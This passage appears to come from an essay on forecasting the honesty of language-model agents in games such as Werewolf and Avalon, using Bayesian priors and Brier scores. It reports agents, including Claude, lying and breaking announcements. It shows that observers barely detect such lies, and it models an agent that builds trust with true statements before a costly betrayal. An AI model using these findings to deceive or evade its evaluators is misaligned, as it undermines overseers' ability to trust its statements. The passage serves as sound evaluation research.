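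Suspicion also responds to events unrelated to honesty. Average suspicion of the doctor was 62.1% when its protection failed and 54.3% when it succeeded. The mix of games may also contribute to the trend. At the reported slope of 1.6 percentage points per round, a rise of 10 points takes about six rounds, but games lasted only 3.4 nights on average. The last points on the curve therefore probably come from a few long games, in which at least one werewolf had survived the votes.

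Despite the rise, suspicion barely separated deceptive statements from honest ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive statement gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. It was 0.55–0.58 in WOLF, where 0.5 is chance. From the published counts, observers flagged 57% of the statements that speakers had labelled deceptive and 44% of those they had labelled honest. About 77% of the flagged statements were deceptive, which sounds good until one notices that 72% of all the statements in that comparison were. (The paper's own summary gives a precision of 72% and a recall of 48%, which don't follow from its counts.)

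In Agarwal and colleagues' table, observers flagged 40% of fabrications, 51% of honest statements and 58% of omissions, which does not support their conclusion that observers catch overt lies and miss subtle ones. The self-labels may be part of the problem, since an observer who correctly spots a lie gets no credit if the speaker labelled it honest. Either way, these suspicion scores are unsuitable as a truthfulness prior.

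### Forgetting old statements

An observer who expects honesty to drift has a reason to give old statements less weight. A forgetting factor $\phi$ between 0 and 1 does this by shrinking the counts before each new statement:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi\,h_{\text{old}} + z, \qquad m_{\text{new}} = \phi\,m_{\text{old}} + (1-z),$$

where $z$ is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. The discounted counts $h$ and $m$ then take the place of the number of true and false statements in the Beta formula. A factor of 1 forgets nothing. A factor of 0.9 averages over about 19 statements by the measure used for WOLF, and 0.3 corresponds to WOLF's own rule.

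Suppose an agent makes 20 true statements, tells one lie and then makes five more true statements. The observer starts from Beta(2,2).

| Forecast of a true statement | Before the lie | Right after it | Five statements later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\phi = 1$ | 92% | 88% | 90% |
| $\phi = 0.9$ | 84% | 77% | 81% |
| $\phi = 0.3$ | 63% | 45% | 63% |

With the shortest memory, a lie no longer affects the forecast after five statements. Forgetting it is acceptable if the agent lied because of a passing crisis, but would be a serious mistake with Sobel's bad adviser, whose one lie permanently reveals its type. The observer also forgets true statements, so even a long run of them can't raise the forecast above 63%.

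No choice of $\phi$ would have let an observer predict the lie. Under all three values, forecast truthfulness is at or near its highest just before the lie. Forgetting helps an observer catch up after behaviour has changed, so it is useful for tracking gradual drift but does little to warn of a planned betrayal.

### Pooling episodes

An evaluator can use other episodes to set the starting prior. If a model's truthfulness averages $\mu$ across episodes and varies between them with variance $v$, a matching Beta distribution has

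$$\alpha+\beta = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{v} - 1, \qquad \alpha = \mu\,(\alpha+\beta).$$

A new episode should change the forecast more when a model's past episodes differed more. Suppose that, on average, 80% of a model's statements in an episode are true. If the standard deviation between episodes is 10 percentage points, the prior is Beta(12,3), and after two true statements in four the forecast is 74%. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the prior is Beta(2.4,0.6), and the forecast after the same four statements is 63%. The estimate of variance between episodes has to exclude the sampling noise from having only a few statements per episode, or the prior will be too weak.

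Pooling episodes by round can predict changes that no single history would reveal. In the Diner's Dilemma of *When Agents Lie*, every Claude agent broke its announcement in Round 0, but only 6% did so in Round 1. After seeing one broken announcement, a player who started from a Beta(2,2) prior would have estimated a 40% chance that Claude would keep its word in the next round, while an evaluator with logs of other episodes would have estimated about 94%. Pooling works only if the model, prompts and opponents stay the same.

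### Conditioning on role and stakes

The most informative prior depends on the agent's situation. An evaluator knows each agent's role and can calculate a separate rate for each, given enough episodes with rotated roles. A player has to average over the roles that the speaker might have:

$$\Pr(\text{true}) = \sum_{r}\Pr(\text{role } r)\,\Pr(\text{true}\mid \text{role } r).$$

In the invented Werewolf game, werewolves lie in 60% of their statements and villagers in 5%. If every lie is false and every other statement is true, a statement by a speaker with a 25% chance of being a werewolf has an 81% chance of being true. This falls to 51% if the speaker has an 80% chance of being a werewolf.

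The probabilities of the players' roles depend on one another, and a separate Beta distribution for each player can't represent that dependence. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Avalon, a game in which a few evil players secretly sabotage group quests. Two of the five players are evil. A quest by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Each pair must include one evil player, so Eve, the fifth player, must be good. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters missed this, although larger models got it right.

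The researchers' own agent, GRAIL, uses a probabilistic model for such deductions, which enforces the number of evil players. A language model reads the chat and outputs only whether suspicion of each player should go up, go down or stay the same. The program turns this output into a prior slightly above, slightly below or exactly 50%. The adjustments are close to zero in the early rounds and grow later, so a little early talk can't produce much confidence. The agent and its teammates won 67% of their games against human players, although a win rate doesn't show whether the probabilities were right.

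Language models may need help reasoning about another player's honesty. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023) tested an early model in games where it had to judge whether an opponent's message was honest. The model chose the best response in 33 of 50 cases, and in all 50 when its prompt included worked examples of tracking beliefs. Current models are far stronger, but an evaluator who wants to know what a player believed about another's honesty should still ask the player for a probability instead of assuming that it updated its beliefs correctly.

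Conditioning on stakes addresses the identification problem but leaves few statements in each group. Kai made only five high-stakes statements, meaning those where telling the truth would put it at a disadvantage. An evaluator can stabilise the estimate more safely with high-stakes statements from other episodes, or from other models in the same situation, than with Kai's 89% truthfulness rate when honesty had no disadvantage. Giving that 89% the weight of four statements would raise the high-stakes forecast from 56% to 73%, solely because Kai told the truth when it had nothing to lose. If no comparable high-stakes statements exist, the evaluator has to create some, for example by placing high-stakes rounds at random points in the game.

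### Testing a prior on new statements

An evaluator can choose between these methods by checking which one predicts best. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - z_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability that statement $i$ is true and $z_i$ is again 1 if it was. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The statements must be held out, meaning that they played no part in the estimate.

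Suppose Kai makes another 20 statements. Ten are free, and all of those are true. Ten are costly, and five of those are true.

| Forecast | Free statements | Costly statements | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No information | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| One rate for everything | 83% | 83% | 0.194 |
| Separate rates | 89% | 56% | 0.132 |

The single rate does badly because costly statements are more common than before. Even the best constant forecast, 75%, would have scored 0.188.

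WOLF's suspicion scores fail this test. When used to forecast whether speakers would label their own statements deceptive, they had Brier scores of 0.26–0.29, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Always forecasting 72%, the deceptive share in the comparison of flags and labels, would have scored about 0.20. Agarwal and colleagues call the scores "underconfident" and suggest recalibrating them. That could correct their general level, but their AUC is below 0.6, so they probably still wouldn't do much better than always forecasting 72%.

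The evaluator checks calibration separately by collecting all statements with a forecast near 80% and seeing whether about 80% were true. With 50 such statements, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points, so a deviation of a few points could be chance. Calibration results should appear alongside the AUC, because a forecaster who gives every agent the same average rate can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whom to believe.

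The choice of held-out data depends on how the prior will be used. Holding out late rounds tests whether the prior stays accurate as behaviour drifts. Holding out whole episodes tests whether it is accurate in new games, and keeps statements with a shared history from appearing in both the fitting data and the test data. To compare two priors, the evaluator should calculate the difference in their Brier scores for each episode and base the standard error on those differences.

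An observer can score well on average and still fail on the round that matters most. In the ten-round game based on Sobel's model, the Beta(2,2) observer updates after every round and predicts nine true statements with growing confidence. Its Brier score over all ten rounds is 0.15, better than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% every time, even though it gave the final lie only a 15% chance. Weighting each round by the points at stake raises its score to 0.42, far worse than that baseline.
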